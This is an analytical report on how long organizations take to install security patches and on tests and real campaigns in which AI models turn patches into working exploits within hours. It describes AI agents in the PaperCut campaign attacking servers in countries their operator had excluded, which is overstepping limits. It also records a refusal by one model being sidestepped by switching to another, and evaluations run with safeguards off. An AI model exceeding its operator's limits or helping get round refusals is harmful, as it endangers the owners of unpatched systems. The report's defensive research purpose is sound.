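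The area under the curve equals the average time a machine stays vulnerable, so a few machines that are fixed very late can raise it a lot. Qualys gives the example of Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. An average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines, which stayed exposed for an average of 52 days each after disclosure, or roughly 20,800 machine-days in total. About 70% of that exposure came after day 23, when the organization had already dealt with more than half of the machines. Fifteen machines were still vulnerable after a year.

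Qualys also gave Verizon a broader set of more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure for 2025. The median does not show how many cases stayed open much longer. In the same data, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and about 9% had no prospect of closing soon.

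Qualys's figure of 9 days and Verizon's of 43 probably differ, even though one company supplied data to the other, because Qualys counts single machines, while Verizon counts a flaw as fully patched only when an organization has dealt with all of its affected machines. Verizon's measure therefore depends on the slowest machine. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting the patch, an organization with 14 machines would have only a 27% chance of patching them all. Real machines aren't independent, since a badly run office tends to neglect many at once, but the arithmetic shows how owners can patch most machines and still leave most flaws only partly fixed.

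### Why Moody's median is twice as long

In October 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's published a median time to patch of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. The details in Poireault (2026), *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, show that the 87-day figure measures something different from Verizon's 43 days, so the gap between them doesn't mean that patching times doubled within a year.

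Moody's counts from the disclosure of the flaw, so its figure includes the time before a scanner detects the flaw. It also appears to include flaws that are still open, because Poireault describes half of the exploited flaws as unfixed after about three months. Both choices raise the median. The data come from Bitsight, a firm that rates companies' security largely by what it can observe from the internet. It therefore sees many servers and network devices, which are slow to patch, and few office laptops, which are patched faster and lower the averages of firms that scan from inside the network.

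Much of Moody's evidence also comes from the same months as Verizon's, because Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

| Source | Clock starts | Cases still open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, median | Detection on a machine | Left out | 9 days |
| Qualys, survival curve | CISA's listing | Included | Half patched by about day 13, 12% open on day 90 |
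| Verizon | Detection | Almost certainly left out | Median of 43 days |
| Moody's | Disclosure | Apparently included | Median of 87 days |

Moody's starting date is more useful for a comparison with attackers, because attackers can start work on the day of disclosure, whether or not the victim's scanner has found the vulnerability. But Moody's figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary office computers, for which the Qualys curve is a better guide.

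An earlier Moody's analysis gave a median of about 59 days for flaws that ransomware groups had used, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. That figure covers only companies whose debt Moody's rates, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 87 and 107 days. Still, organizations patch the most dangerous flaws sooner, as one would hope, though not much sooner.

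### Slower teams or more work

Verizon blames the deterioration on the number of flaws, and its figures offer some support. In the earlier year, the median organization had 11 catalogue flaws to patch, and organizations fully fixed 38% of such flaws, which comes to about 4.2 per organization. A year later, the median was 16 and the share fixed was 26%, which again comes to about 4.2. Multiplying a median by an overall share gives only a rough estimate, but organizations seem to have fixed about the same number of flaws while the number they had to patch grew by almost half.

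Qualys recorded 473 million closed cases in 2025, counted by machine, up from 301 million in 2024. The median time to closure stayed at 9 days, but the share of cases still open on day 28 rose from 27% to 35%. Because the total number of cases also grew, the number still open on that day rose from about 80 million to 184 million. Part of this growth comes from Qualys covering more organizations, so the burden on a single organization rose less steeply than these totals.

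Volume can't be the whole explanation, however. Closed cases also rose from 123 million in 2023 to 301 million in 2024, a much bigger increase than the next year's, yet Abbasi writes that organizations patched faster in 2024 than ever before. Perhaps they had spare capacity that ran out in 2025, or the newer customers in the data patch more slowly. The published totals aren't enough to tell which.

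Whether defenders have become slower or faster since 2022 is even less clear, because the answer depends on which flaws and which day one picks. Among critical flaws, the share still open after a week rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. But Abbasi's totals for all catalogue flaws imply that about 45% were open on day 28 in 2022, compared with 35% in 2025. Qualys, which sells tools that automate patching, stresses the rise among critical flaws in its report.

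It is therefore more accurate to say that organizations were busier in 2025 than that they got worse at patching. The difference matters to a manager deciding whether to hire more people or replace the current ones, but an unpatched machine is equally vulnerable either way.

### The surge of 2026

None of these surveys covers most of 2026, when the number of new CVE records more than doubled from the year before. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new records in January and 16,949 in October. Records that software makers issued for their own products rose by a factor of 2.8, while those from outside researchers and similar sources rose by a factor of 1.6. This suggests that companies that can scan their own source code with AI account for much of the surge. Poireault reports that three consecutive monthly releases from Microsoft each broke the company's record for the number of security updates.

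Only 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's records list an AI system as the finder. This is a minimum, because most records list no tool. The share of new flaws rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

A computer owner's work doesn't double when the number of vulnerability records doubles, because one monthly Windows update can fix hundreds of flaws and takes about as long to install as one that fixes ten. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has also grown far less than the number disclosed. The extra work falls mainly on people who must decide which updates are urgent and on owners of many different products that need separate updates.

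The burden also falls on the people who write the fixes. Many are volunteers who maintain open-source software, and AI can now send them thousands of vulnerability reports. Lbath and colleagues compared what happened to the reports of several programmes.

| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 87 | 94% |
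| Project Zero, Google's research team, 2019–2021 | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, an automated tester, within 90 days | Through the maintainers' own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
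| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, on the HackerOne platform | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Anthropic's 5% will probably rise, because its figures are from November 2026 and include reports that maintainers had received only recently. Low shares can also reflect reports that were wrong and needed no fix. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot allow a fairer comparison, because both shares cover the 90 days after a report. In that time, maintainers fixed 71% of the flaws reported by OSS-Fuzz and 26% of those reported by syzbot. The programmes cover different software, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole difference, but bulk reports clearly had low repair rates years before AI agents sent any.

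By early November, Anthropic's two channels had produced 5,087 reports and 629 fixes. If most of the remaining 4,458 reports are valid, thousands of flaws are known to at least one outside party and have no patch. Each new fix will also give owners another update to install and let attackers compare the new code with the old.

### Why installation takes so long

Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, told an audience in May 2026 that patching faster was "impossible" and that organizations had reached "the speed of light". IT Brew's *By the numbers* also quotes Verizon's finding that even the best organizations fix only 30% to 40% of cases within a week of detection.

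This can't be a general limit, because some computers get their patches much faster. Microsoft's automatic update service, Windows Autopatch, reaches 90% of registered devices in seven days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which patches for programs on company computers could take over six months to reach 90% of machines. The limit seems to depend a good deal on who installs the update and what they install it on.

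In Qualys's figures for 52 individual flaws, the time organizations took to patch varied widely with the type of machine. Qualys chose flaws with well-documented attacks, so the selection probably favours famous ones. The median time to closure was consistently under 14 days for laptops and similar devices, but 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic server and 232 for one in the system that runs Cisco's network equipment.

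Downtime explains part of the difference. Most patches take effect only after a restart, which interrupts a laptop's user for a few minutes but on a router may cut a whole office off from the network. Organizations therefore restart important equipment only during scheduled maintenance periods, often at night or on a weekend. If these come every 30 days and testing takes 14, a patch waits between 14 and 44 days even when nobody makes a mistake. The problem is acute for virtualization software, since restarting one physical machine can interrupt dozens of virtual ones. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) ranks virtualization software second among product categories by share of affected machines left unpatched, behind development tools. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched.

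Companies take time to test updates because updates sometimes break things, and a company that has lost a day's sales to a bad patch will be careful with the next one. In one study of automated security updates to third-party code, which Lbath and colleagues cite, 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. At that rate, 23 updates have a roughly even chance of including at least one failure.

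An organization must also know that it has the vulnerable software. Qualys blames part of the long tail on forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office, and equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department. Software inside other software is even harder to find. Spring4Shell, a flaw in a set of Java components called Spring that many programs include, took a median of 49 days to close and a mean of 266. The owner of such a program often has to wait for the supplier to adopt the fixed component and release an update. In an older study, most software projects kept using outdated components.

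Technology departments cannot patch unsupported versions of software, because the maker has stopped writing patches for them. The owner has to move to a newer version, which may not run on the old hardware or work with a program that the business depends on. Fixing the security problem can therefore require a purchase, which needs a budget and several months of planning.

Industrial and medical equipment combines most of these difficulties. A factory may stop its controllers only for planned maintenance, because stopping them halts production. A hospital often needs the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, and the scanner may still be in use after support for its operating system ends. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* notes that healthcare, education and public finance, which rely on complicated older systems, often patch more slowly than technology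 and telecoms companies. Firms in emerging markets also leave more exploited flaws unpatched, often because they lack security specialists.

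## Testing how fast AI turns a patch into an exploit

Organizations that take one to three months to install a patch used to have some protection, because few people could turn a patch into an exploit. In tests published between June and November 2026, AI models did this in one hour to two days, usually for about 2,000 US dollars or less per exploit. However, the models failed on many of the patches, and every test left out part of what a real attacker has to do.

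### Earlier attempts

Software could turn some patches into exploits before language models existed. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng, 2008) described a method that compared patched and unpatched versions of five Microsoft programs and produced exploits for the unpatched versions. The method worked only on flaws that the patch fixed by adding a missing input check. AI models handle many more kinds of flaw and have superseded it. The paper also warned that slow patch distribution lets people who receive a patch early attack those still waiting for it, which remains true.

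Language models first produced striking results in 2024, when Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang built an agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions but only 7% without, so it depended on a person having already explained the flaw. Newer agents can often work out the flaw from the patch alone, so this result is also out of date.

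### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues gave recent patches to six of Anthropic's Claude models with misuse safeguards switched off. The strongest was Mythos Preview, which the public could not use.

For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the programs in web pages. Each model received the changed code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld Mozilla's advisory and the original finder's demonstration of the flaw, and removed the maintainers' test from the patch. The models had no internet access and made three attempts at each flaw, using up to three million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

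A proof of concept counted if it crashed the old engine but not the fixed one, which rules out crashes with some other cause. Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for 2. Mythos Preview produced its first in about 12 minutes and 13 of its 14 within 40 minutes. In a longer series of 50 attempts per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

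Building exploits was harder. Starting from a working proof of concept, a model had three more attempts to read a secret from a file that the engine should not be able to reach. The exploit again had to work on the old version and fail on the fixed one. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour, including the time for the proof of concept, and built eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none. If Mythos Preview had started as soon as Mozilla published the fix for the flaw it exploited first, it would have had an exploit 18 days before Firefox users could install the corrected version.

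The second half of the study used Windows to test whether private source code protects people who patch late. It covered 21 flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. All were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The models received what anyone could obtain on the day of the update: the old and new files, Microsoft's short advisory, and the output of standard tools that turn compiled files back into rough source code. They could test their programs on a running copy of Windows. An exploit had to work again on a fresh copy, and a separate AI grader checked for cheating.

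Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 came within six hours at a total cost of about $2,200. Opus 4.8 did so with 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. Only Mythos Preview gained full control, using eight flaws at a total cost of $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. The slowest of the eight took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Keeping source code private therefore seems to give owners little extra time against a model this strong.

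The weaker models were much closer to Mythos Preview at causing crashes than at gaining control. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows through almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview, and in several attempts it developed most of the parts of an exploit but never combined them into a working one. Anyone who counted only working exploits would have concluded that Opus 4.8 posed no danger to Windows, even though it may have been one model generation away from exploiting it.

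Microsoft's predictions also look less useful than before. It rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to attract attacks, and Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14. A proof of concept that only causes a crash doesn't disprove a prediction about attacks, but the model also gained full control through a flaw rated "unlikely". An administrator who installs these patches last is relying on ratings that were based on human attackers.

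Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can turn "a month's worth of patches into working exploits in a single afternoon". "A single afternoon" is fair if that person runs all the attempts at the same time, because the time for each exploit is measured from the start of its own attempt. "A month's worth" is an exaggeration. Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 21 flaws, all of one type, drawn from two months of updates, though an attacker often needs only one working exploit.

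### Working from compiled programs alone

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that gave the agents less help. It used 100 past flaws in 53 open-source projects. For each flaw, the agents received only the compiled program from before and after the fix, with no source code or advisory. The researchers had also removed the names of functions, which the Windows test had left in.

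Each agent could call its model about 1,000 times per task. To prove an exploit, it had to retrieve a secret from a separate simulated machine running the unpatched version of the program. The researchers then read the records of successful attempts and rejected any in which the agent had cheated. These researchers, too, had the models' safeguards switched off under special access programmes.

| Agent and model | Flaws reproduced, of 100 | Programs exploited, of 100 | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
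|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Counting the cost of all 100 tasks, Codex's 20 successful exploits cost about $140 each, far less than the $2,000 for Windows. But the targets were easier, because the main test used programs built without several standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with those protections, Codex exploited only two.

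Luck probably explains much of the fall from 20 exploited programs to 2 with the protections added, because Codex has trouble repeating its successes even when the program stays the same. In a separate test on 20 tasks, a single run produced an exploit 11.7% of the time, and at least one of two runs did so 20% of the time. Both runs therefore succeeded about 3.3% of the time (twice 11.7, minus 20), so the chance of a second success after a first was about 29% (3.3 divided by 11.7). At that rate, Codex would have exploited only about six of the 20 programs again without any added protection. The protections may have reduced the number from about six to two, which is still worthwhile but rests on very few cases. Wijayadi and colleagues also attribute part of the difference to failures in delivering the attack to the simulated machine.

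The same variation makes it hard to tell how much the patch helped. On 20 tasks, Codex produced five exploits when it had both versions of the program and two when it had only the old one. That difference could easily be chance. The records of the 26 successful runs are better evidence. In 17, something in the patch led the agent straight to the flaw it exploited. In seven more, the patch affected the search less directly. In four of these, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the same program. A patch can thus lead an attacker to a neighbouring flaw that the patch may not fix.

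Written descriptions of the flaw made little difference to the stronger agents. Codex produced working exploits in 24% of 50 tasks without a description and 20% with one. The GPT-4 agent of 2024 had depended almost entirely on the description.

### Proofs of concept for a few cents

A proof of concept for simpler flaws now costs almost nothing. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the fix for a flaw in a JavaScript package, writes its own description of the flaw, and tries inputs until one triggers it. If it keeps failing, it analyses the failures and rewrites its instructions to the AI model. The paper tests the tool on 190 known flaws with two models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and the more recent Qwen3.7-Plus.

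GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws by itself and on 58.4% with the full tool, which includes an older program for analysing code. Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 77.9% by itself. It did best, at 85.3%, with a simpler version of the tool that left out the older program, because that program lowered its score. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the tool built around it, and attackers get the improvement from a better model without developing anything. The average cost was between 3 and 25 cents per flaw.

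These success rates probably overstate how often the models would succeed on new, serious flaws. The collection is old enough that the models may have seen some of the answers in training, and one of the paper's examples dates from 2018. Almost three quarters of the flaws are also of two types that typically let an attacker freeze a program or tamper with its data, but not take it over.

Tran and colleagues also measured how long attackers can read a fix before the official announcement. They retrieved the GitHub fixes linked from 26,803 CVE records. In 97.1% of cases, the programmer had saved the fix before the record was published, and the median lead was 18 days. This may overstate the attackers' advantage a little, because a fix can sit in a private copy of the code before the project makes it public. Even so, an organization that waits for a CVE record could be more than two weeks behind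 someone who watches the code.

Tran and colleagues built the tool for defenders, who can use a proof of concept to check whether a flaw affects them and whether the patch works. About 70% of the fixes came with no test that would show this. Defenders still have to install the patch after the check, and a proof of concept doesn't speed up installation.

### An open-weight model against Firefox

In all these tests, the researchers chose the flaw and gave the model its patch. A real attacker who wants to use a fix before its release has to find it among many ordinary changes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the model find the fix too in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind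 on cyber*, it is as good at such work as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports a test of GLM 5.3 on the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model received the browser, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of each release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released browser and then gave it no further help. Mozilla publishes such fixes as ordinary improvements, without mentioning the flaw, so the model had to recognize which changes mattered for security.

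The model's goal was to build a web page that would read a file from any visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions, for about $1,000 in computing costs each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. At the time, Firefox users had no update to install for the flaws the model had learned about from the fixes.

The six successes in six attempts were not independent, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Against the most recent versions of Firefox, every attack also needed the same second, unpublished flaw, which the model used to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it, so the model would need to find another one to attack later versions in the same way. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers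 spent about $100,000 on them. They caution that such attempts might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

The $1,000 also excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would have to repeat some of this work but could then reuse it for every new release. None of the companies that ran the model for the researchers refused a request, and none of the requests triggered a safeguard. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same.

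### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that attackers may not need the patch. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of a flaw in an OCaml project. The maintainers had posted a fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, a website that used the software was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned, and they found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the conclusion that an attacker could have done the same "well before the public patch was available".

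This is one person's experience, not a controlled test. Automated scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws, so the ten minutes could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy also knows the code well and already knew what the agents should find, which made it easier to give a useful hint and recognize the right answer. An outsider with the same rumour might have had to sort through many false leads. Both points suggest the story makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is.

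But a larger result makes it more believable. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a run in which agents searched the Linux kernel without patches or rumours to guide them. They found 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. According to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026), the agents built working exploits for them at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Anthropic had paid more per Windows exploit five months earlier, even though its model had the patches to work from. The prices aren't strictly comparable, because Linux's source code is public and Windows' is not. But if a model can search a whole kernel at roughly $1,280 per flaw, it can surely search the one component named in a rumour.

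Coordinated disclosure depends on secrecy, called an embargo. Small leaks used to do little damage to an embargo, because hearing that "something is wrong with the file server" was of no use to most people. Now the maker also has to hide that it is working on a security problem. This is difficult for open-source projects, whose volunteers discuss and review changes in public. Willison agrees with Madhavapeddy that current embargo rules cannot work at such speeds.

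Delays in assigning CVE numbers add to the problem. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on Hacker News that the project had received more than 40 security reports in a month, after about 20 in its first ten years. He said GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE number to a flaw and now took three to four weeks, so rclone published its fixes without one. Until a number is assigned, anyone can study the fix, but organizations that look up new flaws by CVE number will not see it.

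Claude Fable refused to search for the flaw, but this did little to slow Madhavapeddy, who had DeepSeek V4 Pro search for it instead.

### How far the results apply to real attacks

Several features of these tests make AI look more dangerous than it would be in practice. Anthropic tested attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine separately from the rest of the browser. In the full browser, the engine runs inside a restricted process, and an attacker who controls it usually needs another flaw to reach the visitor's files. Eight exploits from 18 patches therefore overestimates how many patches would let a website break into a computer, and the times are also shorter than a full attack would take. GLM 5.3 needed at least 12 hours against the full browser, although it is also a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

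The Windows flaws were all local, which means an attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer, for example with a stolen password. The result is too high as a count of the ways a stranger could break in from the internet, but it is a fair measure of how quickly someone already inside can gain full control, a common step in serious attacks.

Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw by the fastest of three attempts, which understates the time for an attacker who tries only once. An attacker who runs three attempts in parallel would get the same times but would have to pay for all three. The three-attempt limit also understates the number of exploits, since a determined attacker can keep trying. In CyberBinGym, Codex's success rate rose from 11.7% with one attempt to 25% with three.

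Anthropic tested its own models, chose the patches and designed the grading. Lbath and colleagues note that many reports of such abilities come from the organizations that build the systems. A company that sells AI benefits when its models seem powerful, so any bias probably makes the results too high. It is unlikely to be large, because the university researchers and Epoch AI also obtained working exploits within hours or days, using other companies' models. But their results don't confirm Anthropic's exact figures.

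The Claude and CyberBinGym tests ran with safeguards switched off, so their results also overstate what an ordinary customer of those companies could achieve, since some of that customer's requests might be refused. This caveat doesn't apply to someone who has bypassed the safeguards or runs an equally capable open-weight model.

Most importantly, the tests leave out the rest of the attack. The attacker still has to find computers that run the vulnerable version, get the exploit to them, make it work on machines that differ from the test machine, and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge most of this. The measured times therefore understate how long a whole attack takes, and none of the tests can show by how much. Experienced criminal groups already have much of what these steps require, so they may lose little time. For a beginner, these steps could easily take longer than creating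 the exploit.

The tests also don't measure how much faster AI is than a human expert, because no expert attempted the same tasks. Xiao and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, and with a 2023 flaw in Citrix's network equipment, for which a public exploit took about two weeks. But those intervals include any time before somebody started work. An expert who began at once might have needed only a few days, so "from weeks to hours" probably overstates the speed-up. It is clearer that AI now lets a person without an expert's skills get an exploit and work on twenty patches at once.

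However, the success rates from June are likely to be too low for the best models of December 2026. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's study came out before Claude Fable 5, and AI companies have released several stronger models since. OpenAI's Linux run also suggests that the cost of an exploit is falling quickly. For flaws that the best December models can exploit at all, one hour to two days is probably a cautious estimate of how long they need to write the exploit.

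## Checking whether AI has made real attacks faster

In tests, AI models can write exploits within hours, but those tests can't show whether real attacks now come sooner. The best evidence comes from two campaigns between August and October 2026. In attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing printers, AI agents did much of the technical work and reached the first victim in under four hours. Attackers targeting PHP, a programming language for websites, made millions of attempts within a day of the patch, with few confirmed break-ins, and AI's role is less clear. The records that cover many flaws show no speed-up, but they end in July 2026, before either campaign.

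### The PaperCut campaign by the clock

PaperCut's maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to build exploits for two flaws in the software. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a worldwide network of decoy machines, had been tracking the attacker's server since early July, when the server was being used to attack network equipment from several manufacturers. GreyNoise could therefore date most steps of the campaign to the minute.

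| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the start of work |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the patch | 0 |
| 15:54 | The agents compare the two versions and develop exploits | 1 h 10 min |
| 16:09 | A newly built tool finds 462 possible targets | 1 h 25 min |
| 16:35 | The attacker sets up a practice network | 1 h 50 min |
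| 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia | 3 h 55 min |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins | 17 h 45 min |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 servers taken so far | 32 h 27 min |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in that GreyNoise lists | 49 h |

The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, which also accepts other companies' models. A person was still in charge. At 16:04 on the first day, the attacker received a request for permission to continue, and that evening 28 countries were excluded from the target list. GreyNoise's timeline has no entries from 21:00 until 07:00 the next morning, which is midnight to 10:00 in Moscow, so the attacker may have been asleep.

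When the mass campaign started, hundreds of agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end, they had taken over at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Schools and other educational institutions owned 204 of the servers, probably because so many use PaperCut.

The 26 seconds are weak evidence that AI made the attack faster, because ordinary automated tools can also attack many machines at once. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers without any AI. The four hours before the first break-in are better evidence, because a person would otherwise have had to compare the versions, write the exploits and build the tools by hand. The attacker's software also found and fixed one of its own bugs during the campaign, which would normally have taken a person some time.

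It is harder to estimate how much sooner the attack came because of AI, because nobody did the same job without it and this attacker already had experience of breaking into other products. If a skilled person would have needed two days to do the work, the first break-in would have come about six days after the advisory instead of four. AI would then have cut the work time by more than 90% but the time to exploit by only a third, because the attacker did nothing about the flaw for the first four days. The time to exploit would fall by a much larger share for an attacker who starts on the day of the advisory.

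Only 12 organizations lost control of their whole network, though the attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers and more sensitive system secrets from 147. GreyNoise partly credits ordinary security measures for limiting the damage. In one case, a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the attack. But the attacker also left many victims alone for days after the first break-in. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, so a more persistent attacker might have taken over many more networks.

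The agents also made mistakes, so faster attacks may be sloppier too. Twenty of the servers were in countries on their list of places not to attack, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents ignored the list.

### Millions of attempts on PHP

PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP that can let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The flaws are in the language itself, so a website can be vulnerable even if its own code has no mistakes. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that about 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP.

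AI most clearly helped the defenders. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of its programme for finding flaws in open-source software. The security company Wiz independently found both flaws. The finders reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers in August, and the maintainers planned to release the patches at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

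Details of the flaws stayed secret for about two months but leaked shortly before the update was released. On 20 October, the maintainers announced that a critical update would come the next day, but gave no technical details. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that the security firm watchTowr reproduced one of the flaws before the release, and that technical information then leaked. Poireault traces a leak to a pseudonymous user of the Hacker News forum on 20 October. French public bodies, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches.

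Attackers also started before the patches were released. Amazon found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoy machines on 17 October, four days before the release and three days before the forum leak. Its decoys then received several different exploits from about 02:00 on 21 October, twelve hours before the release. By 07:34 that day, hosting companies had reported several incidents to the website-security firm Patchstack. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next morning.

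OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) gives later dates for the first attempts. OffSeq, a smaller security firm, saw its first clear attempt at 16:21 on 21 October, more than two hours after the patches. It also received requests at 21:57 on 20 October that resembled one way of attacking the flaws, but it is less confident about these because they lacked a telltale element. It searched the previous six weeks of its records for that element and found no instances.

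Amazon's and OffSeq's dates are compatible, because each company can report only what reached its own decoys. OffSeq has five main sensors and a modest number of other decoys, while Amazon can watch far more addresses because it runs one of the world's largest cloud services. Someone quietly testing an exploit on 17 October could easily have missed OffSeq's machines. Amazon recorded the earliest known attempt, and the rush began in the night before the patches came out.

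It is unclear who made the attempt on 17 October. Amazon suspects a malicious attacker because the request came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, but security researchers use such services too. The sender may have received leaked details or found the flaw independently. Calif and Wiz had both found it within a short time, so a third discovery would not be surprising, whether or not it involved AI.

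### Confirmed break-ins

The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of victims. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, a Dutch research group's decoys had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. That afternoon, there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in.

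Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers. Karimi had deliberately set up the servers to make the attack easier, so the takeovers prove that attackers had working exploits, but not that the exploits worked on ordinary websites.

Reports of confirmed break-ins emerged over the next few days. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws. The Israeli security firm Dream found a larger campaign by a suspected Chinese group against 24 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic entering an organization's network. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, gives the total as 25 firewalls and management servers. Palo Alto Networks, which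 makes them, confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers.

Dream's reconstruction shows that the group was selective. The group found about 19,000 firewalls with management pages open to the internet, and about 5,000 of them revealed which software version they ran. It then kept only those in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with a suitable version. That left 240 targets, and it broke into 24 of them. It did no more than leave itself a way back into 22 of these, and concentrated on the other two, which belonged to a network affiliated with the US government.

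The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, which PHP's maintainers no longer support, so none of the official releases of 21 October fixed them. Their owners needed an update or other protection from Palo Alto Networks. Because they had nothing to install on 21 October, that date is the wrong starting point for measuring how long they took to patch.

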